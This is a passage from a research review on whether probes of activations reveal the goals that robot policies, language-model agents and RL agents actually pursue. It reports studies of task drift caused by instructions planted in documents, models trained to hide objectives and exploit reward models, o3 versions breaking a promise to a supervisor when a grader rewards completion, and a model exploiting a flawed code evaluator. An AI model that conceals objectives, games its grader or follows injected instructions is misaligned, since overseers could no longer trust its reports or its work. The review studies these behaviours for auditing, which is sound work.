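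Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that the scene determines which movement is made. The 99.6% replay result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two overwritten layers are at the end of an 18-layer network, where the next movement is probably almost settled. As with the imitation model, overwriting layers that late is likely to replace the movement rather than the goal behind it. The unmodified arm also found the displaced object, so the policy can use the current image.

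Grant and colleagues' changes on the picture-and-text side are more relevant to the goal. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed only 6% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks in one test. When they inserted activations recorded on that side during runs with the correct instruction, success rose to 80%. Those activations also carry visual information, but editing only the instruction's tokens also restored the choice of goal in four of the five policies tested. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. So information at the instruction's tokens can determine which task a policy performs, at least when no other instruction competes with it.

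### From a name to a location

In October, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, traced how an instruction becomes a reach in π0.5 and two other policies, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. They distinguished the requested object S, the layout V, which assigns each object a location, and the target's location

G = V(S).

In this report's terms, S is the goal identity. G combines that identity with the layout, much as the cart's product combined the goal with the motor.

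Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The researchers ran the policy on a second input, copied some of the activations into the original run, and checked whether the planned reach turned towards the banana. The second input could differ in the request, the layout or both, and the outcome depends on what the copied activations contain:

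| What differs in the second input | If they contain the requested object | If they contain the layout | If they contain the target's location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request and layout, so the target is still on the left | Turns | Turns | Stays |
| Request only | Turns | Stays | Turns |
| Layout only | Stays | Turns | Turns |

In the early layers, the object's name behaved like the first kind of content and the image tokens like the second. In deeper layers, the text tokens behaved like the third. Copying them could redirect the reach even when the two instructions were identical, because these tokens now contained the target's location from the image.

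The action expert received almost only the location. When both the request and the layout differed, replacing its input from any layer, or from any three neighbouring layers, moved the planned reach at most 2.2% of the way to the other object. A probe trained to read "apple" or "banana" from this input could succeed if each object always had its own side of the table, but would fail once they swapped sides.

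π0.5 has a further route. When only the request differed, the two runs had identical pictures, yet copying the image tokens from the middle layers still redirected the reach. This is possible because π0.5's image tokens can draw on the instruction. In the other two policies they can't, and the same change had no effect. It also means that the small attention share that Jiang and colleagues measured for π0.5's instruction tokens may leave out much of the instruction's influence.

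These results contradict any general claim that the encoded target has no control over action. But the method measures how far the reach shifts toward the reach that the other instruction would produce, so it works only in scenes where changing the instruction changes the reach. It can show how the instruction works when the policy follows it, but not why the instruction fails in Jiang's scenes. The experiment also covered only the first planned movement, with 13 pairs of objects and two possible locations.

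### Going where the object used to be

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, examined the failures themselves. They noticed that a third rule also fits the demonstrations: "go to the place where the named object was in training". To separate it from the scene rule, they chose five LIBERO-Object scenes and requested objects whose training place differed both from their current position and from the scene's usual target. They recorded where the gripper first closed:

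| Policy | Episodes | Scene's usual place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Grant and colleagues could decode which category of prompt OpenVLA-OFT had received with more than 99% accuracy, yet the new request never changed where its gripper went. In the π policies, the requested object does control the movement, but it does so by selecting a remembered place.

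This is hard to reconcile with Jiang's finding that π0.5 went for the original object in 86.5% of trials. The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. Across the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the target always stands in one of two places. Suppose π0.5 goes to the place where the requested object stood in training. If the original target stood in that same place, π0.5 would appear to be going for the original target. If the requested object was already there, π0.5 would appear to be following the request. Zhang and colleagues excluded both situations. In the remaining cases, though, π0.5 should have gone for some third object, and that can have happened in at most 0.5% of Jiang's trials. The two groups may have used different versions of the policy.

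π0.5 often seems to locate the requested object even as its arm goes elsewhere. In the changed-request scenes, attention from the object's name to the object itself was 4.5 times the average for the image. It was 2.3 times the average at the training place and no higher than average at the scene's usual place. In the same way, the maze network's channels could mark the cheese correctly while the mouse walked to the corner.

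Attention alone doesn't show that this information affects the arm, so Zhang and colleagues separately blocked two routes from the instruction to π0.5's action expert. One route passes through the image tokens, and the other is direct. For this test, they kept the instruction the same but swapped the requested object with another, so the requested object was no longer where it had been in training.

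| Route blocked | Reached the moved object, out of 200 | Went to its training place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

So the route through the image was already guiding some reaches to the object, while the direct route was sending the arm back to the old place. With the objects in their original positions, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes when the direct route was blocked. Both routes send the arm to the same place in that layout, so success rates measured there can't reveal the conflict.

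Zhang and colleagues used the same measurements to correct the policy without retraining it. If v is the update that the action expert predicts at one refinement step, v_g is the part that disappears when they block the image tokens from reading the objects' names, and v_d is the part that disappears when they block the direct route. They replaced v with

v + 5v_g − v_d.

Across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved targets, the correction raised the share of episodes in which the gripper closed first on the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which the policy completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. When the target was the milk, the policy never reached it in 50 episodes without the correction, but did so in 46 with the correction.

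The correction did not improve results for the BBQ sauce in these tests. In π0.5, attention from the name "BBQ sauce" showed little preference for the bottle, so the correction had no useful signal to amplify. Jiang's attention example used the same object and may not be typical of the other objects.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the correction by requesting a different object in an unchanged scene instead of moving the target. They used the object tasks of LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. The correction raised the rate at which π0.5 reached the requested object from 7.4% to 28.4%.

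## Language-model agents: goal squares, competing instructions and trained-in objectives

The robot policies received their goal as text and the scene as pictures. A language-model agent can receive both as text. It can also reason in words before it acts, so researchers can probe its internal states before and after it has worked out a move. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated small grids.

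### A blurred map of the grid

The prompt contains the whole grid, with one symbol per cell, and an instruction to get from the model's own cell, A, to the goal, G, in as few steps as possible. The model answers with one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open rooms to mazes. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

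The researchers read the activations at the last three tokens before the model begins to reason. These tokens belong to the chat format and follow the grid, so any information they contain about the grid must have come from earlier tokens. A probe takes the activations and a cell's coordinates, and predicts whether the cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every cell produces a map of the grid. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of the cells correctly, compared with about 39% at best for a linear probe.

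Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the linear probe had little chance of success. For each kind of cell c, it computes a score

a_c · h + b_c x + d_c y + e_c

and picks the kind with the highest score. On any one grid h is fixed, so such a probe can only cut the map into straight-edged blocks, at most one for each kind of cell. It could not draw scattered walls even if the activations listed every wall's position in a linearly readable way. A linear probe that predicted the goal's row and column from h alone would be a fairer test.

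The non-linear probe identified the true goal cell in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the grid size, but it also labelled nearby cells as the goal. On the 15 × 15 grids, Arghal and colleagues found that only 7% of the cells labelled as the goal were correct, because the probe labelled about twelve cells per grid. Its top prediction was less than two steps from the goal on average.

After the model had reasoned, the decoded map's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and its recall for the goal cell fell from 83% to 56%. But a separate decoder got better at predicting the next move, from 41.5% correct before reasoning to 66.5% afterwards. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from its surroundings to the choice of a move. The written reasoning may account for some of this, because the model has usually chosen a move in the text by then, and the activations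 can carry a trace of that choice.

It is less clear that the decoded map guides the model. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, which is consistent with a model acting sensibly on an imprecise map. But moving the goal a square or two at random would also make some of the wrong moves right, so the 57.9% should be compared with the percentage for random shifts.

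The researchers also copied activations from a run in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens that the probes read. Copying all layers did change it, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. But copying all layers at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and at the token just before the answer, the model has already chosen its move.

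The objective in every episode was to reach G, so the probe recovers where the goal is, like the cheese-tracking channels in the maze network, and not which goal applies. To vary the goal, an experiment could mark two squares, P and Q, and name one in the prompt. The informative test would be to swap the decoded value and see whether the model walked to the other square.

### A key with nothing to open

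The same researchers built grids in which a locked door blocks the way to the goal. The model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. The 75% is not very striking, because any step takes the agent either closer to the key or farther away, so chance alone might give about 50%. Also, only 2.8% of the model's moves were non-optimal, so the figure is based on few moves.

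In a third set of grids, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key, a small difference for about 100 pairs of runs.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler possible explanation is the prompt for these grids, which explains that keys open doors and tells the model to fetch the key first if a door blocks its path. A model that applied this advice too broadly would behave in much the same way. Giving the key a neutral symbol and dropping the advice would help separate the two explanations.

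The probes could not detect the key's influence on the model, because the researchers trained and ran them only on grids without keys, and "key" was not among the labels. Adding that label would only show where the key was. To detect the key's influence, a probe would have to predict which of the two routes the model was about to take. It would need activations recorded during or after the reasoning, since two runs with the same prompt have identical activations until the model starts to write.

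### When a document contains its own instruction

An agent that reads documents for a user may come across an instruction in one of them. It then has two candidate tasks in the same context, which is closer to a question of goal identity. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, use the term "task drift" for a departure from the user's task that such text causes, and they tried to detect it from activations. They recorded the activations at the last token when the model had only the user's request, recorded them again after it had also read the document, and took the difference:

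Δ = h(request and document) − h(request)

A linear probe on Δ then predicted whether the document contained an instruction. Across six models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC at the first layer was between 0.62 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For every model, it reached at least 0.99 at some later layer. In the largest model, AUROC peaked at 0.994 in the first half of the network and fell to 0.933 by the end.

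The probe detected more than a change of subject. In one test, the same questions appeared in documents either as requests to the model or as part of the ordinary prose. In a small model, a probe could barely tell the two apart at layers 0 and 7, where it scored 0.62 and 0.58, but it scored about 0.99 from layer 15 on.

Still, the probe detects whether there is a second instruction, not which task the model is carrying out. When Abdelnabi and colleagues let the models respond, the models sometimes carried out the second instruction. A distance that another kind of probe computed from the activations was comparable whether or not they did. So the signal seems to show that the model has registered an instruction, whichever task it goes on to do, much as the robot policies encoded "milk" but reached for the ketchup.

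One result, however, shows that the signal depends partly on how the model treats the text. When a model had to summarise recorded conversations full of requests, a firmer warning to ignore those requests reduced the distance from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as for a document with no instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear what the activations capture.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, asked how deep in the model a similar signal begins to affect behavior. Their prompts kept a command fixed and changed its role. In one prompt the user asks the model to carry out a calculation, and in another to summarize a note containing the same words. A linear probe on Qwen-2.5-7B distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.924, even when quotation marks were paired with one role in training and the other in testing. A baseline using seven surface features,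 such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

For the effect on action, they used pairs of requests, one of which called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. They swapped only the component of the activations that lies along the direction separating the two roles:

| Layer | Tool choice changed by swapping the role component | Changed by swapping everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
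| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 98% | 7% |

The role could already be read at layers where swapping this component had no effect. In the imitation model, too, the best layers for reading differed from the best layers for control.

The late effect is odd because both requests in a pair are genuine instructions. A direction that encoded only "instruction or data" should have about the same value in both, so the swap should change nothing. The direction may also encode the upcoming action, which differs between carrying out a calculation and summarising a note. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap tests sensitivity along this direction and does not isolate a difference in role. A probe on the Game of Hidden Rules could similarly detect the planned move instead of the rule.

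In longer tasks with tools, editing along this direction made little difference. On one set of tasks, the agent followed the document's instruction in 34.6% of runs without an edit and about as often with it. The signal for the text's status was readable, but it did not control the agent's actions here. The researchers then computed another direction by comparing separate runs in the same setting in which the agent had or had not followed the document. Editing along that direction lowered the rate to 21.2%, but directions computed from the agent's behavior in this way transferred poorly to other settings.

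### Objectives that training puts in the weights

Training can also give a model an objective that appears in no prompt. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models (programs that score a language model's answers during training) and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That count alone does not show how much interpretability contributed.

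Auditors of such a model have to look for unusual features or behaviour, because an ordinary goal probe would not help when the objective never varies.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured more directly what interpretability adds. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias against AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model, either through chat alone or with one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, a guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. It used a second model to write many pieces of text for the investigated model to continue.

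The five interpretability tools helped mainly on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

A sparse autoencoder helped expose one model's bias against AI regulation. Its active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and they helped the investigator identify the bias in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. The features only indicated the topic, so the investigator still had to ask about regulation to discover the model's attitude. Another model hard-coded the expected test answers into its programs. The autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions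 about puzzles and code and missed the habit.

Results like these depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small models with seven training methods. Mixing the behaviour into a model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards, often made it harder to find with interpretability methods. In October, *How to train your model organism* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its planted bias and how well an auditor did without access to the model's internals. Success on planted objectives may therefore overstate how well auditors could find an objective that nobody planted.

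Another approach is to get the model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that each model would report its own behaviours. They then added these weights to an open reconstruction of the reward-exploiting model. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the extra weights, but it never reported optimising for reward-model scores.

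The extra weights may have reported no aim because they had learned to report one behaviour per model, and could miss an aim that lies behind dozens of behaviours. Alternatively, the reconstruction may have acquired a collection of habits with no single aim. The model had generalised to one of the 16 behaviours without direct training, which is some evidence against this second explanation.

### Knowing what the grader rewards

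A model can encode which answers a reward model favours without aiming for a high score. To distinguish the information from the aim, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and measured how its behaviour changed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

They train two copies of a model on invented documents. For the first copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers some option f and a developer that prefers the opposite. For the second copy, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of outputs with option f, the measure is

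logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(developer prefers f)

where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste in code might assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake. The documents describe what each party prefers and never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

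Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then has to choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. The last column applies their formula to the published percentages:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
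| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A probe for that belief could be equally accurate in both versions, so it would not reveal this difference. In tests of coding style, the researchers checked whether later versions had just learned the documents better, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the trend. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else.

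A model may still need to know about the grader before it can exploit it. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the model visibly exploited a flawed evaluator only once it also showed measurable knowledge of what the evaluator would accept. Safety behaviour could partly suppress the exploitation in models that had this knowledge.

Some evidence from activations bears on the same distinction. Højmark and colleagues summarise two findings that Anthropic published about its Claude models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in the activations in about 5% of sampled episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. This finding is evidence only about what the model knew. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish environments that were easier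 to exploit from harder ones, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

The steering result is stronger evidence because it suggests that the network uses the information the probe detects. But steering could also reduce reward simply by disrupting the model. If the model had been pursuing the grader's approval, the steered version should still complete the tasks as intended and lose only the reward it got from exploiting the grader.

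## From a decoded goal to a claim about a proxy goal

A model can represent what its grader rewards without pursuing it. Likewise, decoding a goal from an agent's internal states doesn't show that the agent pursues a proxy goal. This problem starts with the labels researchers use to train the probe.

### Three labels for one episode

Suppose an agent is told to fetch either a cup or a sponge from a room that contains both. In 98% of episodes, the floor is red when the request is for the cup and blue when it is for the sponge. The intended goal is to fetch the requested object, while the proxy goal is to fetch the cup when the floor is red and the sponge when it is blue.

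A probe that reads only the proxy's target will predict the requested object correctly in 98% of episodes. In the other 2%, the distinguishing episodes, it scores 0% on the intended goal and 100% on the proxy. A test of 1,000 episodes would include only 20 of these, so the failures would barely lower the average accuracy.

An imperfect probe makes this harder to spot. If the goals agree in a share q of episodes, and the probe reads the proxy's target correctly with probability p in every kind of episode, its accuracy on the intended goal is

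qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

With q = 0.98 and p = 0.95, this is 93.2%. An equally good probe of the intended goal would score 95%, and few people would worry about the 1.8-point difference. On the distinguishing episodes, the two probes would score 5% and 95%.

There is also a third label, the object that the agent actually fetches. Suppose the agent follows the floor in 70% of distinguishing episodes and the instruction in the other 30%. A perfect probe would then get these scores, depending on what it reads:

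| What the probe reads | Requested object, all episodes | Requested object, distinguishing episodes | Floor's object, distinguishing episodes | Fetched object, distinguishing episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requested object | 100% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Floor's object | 98% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Object the agent will fetch | 98.6% | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The three rows barely differ in the first column. If the agent always followed the floor, the second and third rows would be identical, and we couldn't tell from any probe score whether the probe had found the agent's target or just the colour of the floor.

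The probe's training data matter as much as its test data. If the network encodes both the instruction and the floor, a probe trained on ordinary episodes can use either, and will probably use whichever is easier to read. Its errors on distinguishing episodes then reflect what the probe learned, which may not be what the agent pursues. It is better to vary the floor and the instruction independently and train a separate probe for each label. A third object would also help, because with only two, every wrong answer for one goal is a right answer for the other, so even a malfunctioning probe can seem to have found the proxy.

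### Which situations distinguish the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the distinction formally. Let V^R(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended reward R, and let R̃ be the proxy reward. A level is non-distinguishing if

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ),

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A level is "possibly C-distinguishing" if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the highest intended return.

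This definition concerns training, where a non-distinguishing level can never penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly, and it is too permissive for identifying an agent's goal. Suppose walls seal off the corner in a cheese maze. All policies are then equally good at reaching the corner, including those that ignore the cheese, so the level counts as possibly distinguishing. But an agent that walks to the cheese there has not shown that it prefers cheese to the corner. A test of the agent's goal needs levels where it can reach either target and where a good route to one is a bad route to the other.

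The 98% in the example is realistic. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on a fixed mix of levels, the agents in two of three environments pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

A researcher can only label the proxies that come to mind. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to reach a yellow line generally preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this in a simpler environment and found that changing only the random seed could reverse the preference. It traced the behaviour to the colour channel (red, green or blue) that the agent had happened to learn to use to detect its goal. Yellow on a screen is red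 plus green, so an agent that relied on the green channel would pick the yellow gem over the red line. "Yellow" and "line" would both be wrong labels for that agent's goal.

### A proxy that never varies

In the cup example, the proxy selects different objects in different rooms. The CoinRun agent's proxy, "run to the end", is the same in every episode. If the label G is constant, its entropy is zero, and the information that activations h can provide about it is

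I(h; G) ≤ H(G) = 0.

A probe trained on this label would be right 100% of the time without using any information from the network. Its accuracy would therefore not show whether the agent has the goal, which may be stored only in the weights, as the Craftax grafts illustrated.

Even in the cup example, only the proxy's target varies. The rule that the floor determines the target is constant, and a probe for the target won't detect it. Researchers have to infer the rule from how the target changes when they change the floor.

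Comparing networks is one way to make a constant goal vary. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used 20 language models, each fine-tuned to have one of five hidden concepts. Linear probes trained on activations from all the models together could identify the concept at each of the three depths tested. But the probes might only be identifying individual models, since fine-tuning leaves other traces too. Training the probes on some of the models and testing them on others with the same concepts would address this. The approach also requires several networks with known goals, which an auditor looking for one unknown objective usually doesn't have.

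Another option is to use a policy whose parameters people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree to cross a room with lava and reach a goal square. The training room was always the same, and the tree learned a policy that did not generalize to rooms with the lava and goal elsewhere. This problem was visible in the tree's rules, so finding it did not require specially designed test rooms. A maze network has millions of weights, so nobody can inspect it this way.

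### Knowing the intended goal and pursuing another

An accurate probe for the intended goal does not prove that the agent will behave well either. The robot policies that encoded the requested object but reached for another are one example, though the encoded object could have been little more than a trace of the instruction. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports a stronger case in a language model that learned to write programs for a flawed evaluator.

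Before the model assessed a given program, one direction in its activations predicted whether it would say the program solved the task (AUROC 0.86), and another predicted whether it would say the evaluator would accept the program (AUROC 0.90). Over training, the model got better at recognising the intended goal but pursued it less. When it reasoned about programs that satisfied the evaluator but failed the task, it acknowledged the failure 11% of the time early in training and 74% of the time late in training. Over the same period, the share of its own programs that exploited the evaluator rose to about 65%.

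The researchers then took a version of the model that exploited the evaluator 40% of the time and switched its training to the intended reward. Exploitation fell to 3%, but a combined score for the model's knowledge of the task, the evaluator and the gap between them stayed near 0.73. The model therefore behaved very differently with almost the same level of knowledge. The researchers obtained this score by questioning the model, not from its activations. When they brought the flawed evaluator back, exploitation returned to 25% within 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time.

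Removing the directions from the activations lowered exploitation by 26 percentage points and barely affected the model's accuracy on coding tasks without an evaluator. This is evidence that the model used the knowledge. But removing that knowledge would reduce exploitation even if something else in the network determined the model's goal.

### Mixtures of goals

An agent can pursue different goals at different times. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) used a simple environment where the agent's input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice was often inexplicable. The paper's tentative explanation is "implicit goal conditioning", in which subtle features of the environment act as an unintended instruction.

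A pursued goal that varies is better for a probe than a constant proxy. Because it varies, the claim that "the agent pursues the proxy" is incomplete unless we say how often and under what conditions. As with the three distances in the cheese maze, a probe has to outperform the best prediction from visible features. Otherwise, it may only be detecting the implicit instruction.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) mapped such preferences from behaviour alone. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and copies of them then trained on a second goal, which produced 96 more agents. They tested all 108 agents on the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training. They ran 100 episodes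 per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

They gave each object a score V for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_B − V_A)).

The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The predictions used the same agent's other choices, not its training history. Their accuracy shows that the choices were fairly consistent, although the agents never had to choose between these pairs in training.

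Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. To predict preferences from training, Brown and Young built a separate model and fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. It assigns a value to each feature, and an object's value is the sum over its features. If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, training on an object with features φ changes the list of values w to approximately

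w + [(c − φ · w) / ‖φ‖²] φ

where c is the value that the trained object should reach. Take c = 2 and start all values at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, that object already has a value of 1 because it is red. The missing 1 is split equally, so "red" rises to 1.5 and "ring" to 0.5, while "cross" stays at 1. The agent's last goal was a red ring, with a value of 2, but it would still prefer a red cross, with a value of 2.5.

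The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. They also used only one network design and one random seed per agent, which is a limitation given how much the seed mattered in the colour-and-shape study.

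### What a probe could add to these tests

We can't tell from behavioural scores why an agent treats two objects alike. Brown and Young found that training on one feature sometimes changed how much agents valued another. The network might not distinguish the two features, or it might distinguish them but respond to both the same way. A probe for shape in the later layers could help separate these explanations. Activations might also predict some of the choices that the scores get wrong, and could show how early in an episode the agent settles on an object.

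A probe could help most when behaviour doesn't reveal an agent's goal. In a red room with a request for the cup, an agent that follows the floor and one that follows the instruction both fetch the cup. If a probe could tell them apart there, researchers would not have to wait for a blue room with the same request. But to check that the probe works, they would first need episodes in which the two agents behave differently, or other agents with known goals. A probe is therefore most useful for extending conclusions from safe tests to situations that are rare, or that are expensive or dangerous to stage.

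### The same goal in different networks

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that this approach may be looking for something that isn't there. Two networks can be directed towards cheese in completely different ways, and one network can use several methods, which philosophers call multiple realisability. As a demonstration, the paper describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then training linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Given enough data, the probes did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded.

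The paper concedes that the probes' biases might explain the result. One reason they might is that the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. A layer with 10 units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways that all compute the same function, and a probe on raw weights has to learn that these arrangements are equivalent. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this difficulty by giving every network the same inputs and examining the resulting activations. Each network had learned to reproduce one image, and the task was to identify what the image showed. Their method was 98.6% accurate for handwritten digits and 58.0% accurate for small photographs in ten categories. An earlier method that read the weights directly, but accounted for these rearrangements, reached 96.6% on the digits. So chance performance by a standard probe doesn't show that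 the information is missing from the weights.

A single agent's weights are fixed, so unit 7 is the same unit in every episode, and a probe that reads the agent's activations doesn't need to work on any other network. A claim about one agent also doesn't have to meet the harder demand considered in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), that a probe trained on one model should have a counterpart in any other model with identical outputs, however different its weights.

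This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. One network may use separate codes for the same goal in different situations, so a probe that works in red rooms may fail in blue ones. The paper also points out that goals need not be fully internal. A mouse may learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow". No probe for "cheese" can settle whether the mouse's goal is cheese or something yellow, because the two descriptions differ only in situations where the cheese isn't yellow or something else is.

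### A protocol for the claim

A behavioural version of the claim can be made without a probe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises one formal account of goal misgeneralization from 2022 as two conditions. Goal-directed behaviour must explain the agent's actions better than undirected behaviour does, and the agent must earn little of the intended reward. The first condition excludes agents that are merely incompetent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for incompetence by confirming that their agents earned a high return on ordinary levels and a high proxy return on levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one.

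The stronger claim is that something inside the agent selects the proxy's target. For the cup and sponge agent, this would mean that the floor sets an internal target and the target controls where the agent goes. Researchers would vary the floor, the instruction, the positions of the objects and the physics independently, and then run these tests:

| Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
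| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the floor and the instruction disagree | The agent takes a good route to the floor's object, wherever it is | The agent fetches the requested object, or reaches neither |
| Change only the floor, then only the instruction | The decoded target changes with the floor but not with the instruction | The decoded target changes with the instruction |
| Train the target probe under one set of physics and test it under another | The probe still identifies the target | The probe fails or reverses its answers |
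| Swap the decoded target during a run | The agent goes to the other object by a suitable route | The agent stumbles, repeats an old movement or carries on as before |
| Swap the code for the requested object, if there is one | The agent still goes to the floor's object | The agent changes its target |

The first test comes before the others, because an agent that fetches the requested object in these rooms isn't pursuing this proxy. If only that test succeeds, the agent behaves as if it pursues the proxy but might not have a stored target. The second test cannot establish much by itself, because a probe that reads the colour of the floor would pass it. The target swap rules this out only if it leaves the network's information about the floor unchanged, which researchers can check with a separate probe for the floor.

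Some failures damage the claim more than others. If swapping the decoded target has no effect, the network may have a second copy of it, so the claim is unproven rather than refuted. If the probe's outputs reverse under new physics, it has probably found a code for movements, like the cart's product code. If the agent changes its target when researchers swap the code that represents the requested object, the instruction has some control, and a mixture of goals becomes more likely than a pure proxy.

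The number of distinguishing episodes limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the agent follows the floor in all 150 of 150 such episodes, researchers can be 95% confident that it does so at least 98% of the time in rooms of that kind. It could still behave differently in other kinds of room. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for any finite set of test inputs, there are two networks of a common type that agree on all of them but differ on other inputs.

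The tests that decode a varying target don't apply to a constant proxy such as the CoinRun agent's, but the behavioural test does, and researchers can add evidence from the weights. As with the Craftax agent, they could retrain a copy to pursue the coin, graft the weights that changed most into the original agent, and check that it then seeks coins in new levels while still avoiding obstacles. Success would again not show where the agent had kept its old goal. In the hidden-objective audits, the auditors also have to discover the candidate proxy before they can design any of these tests.
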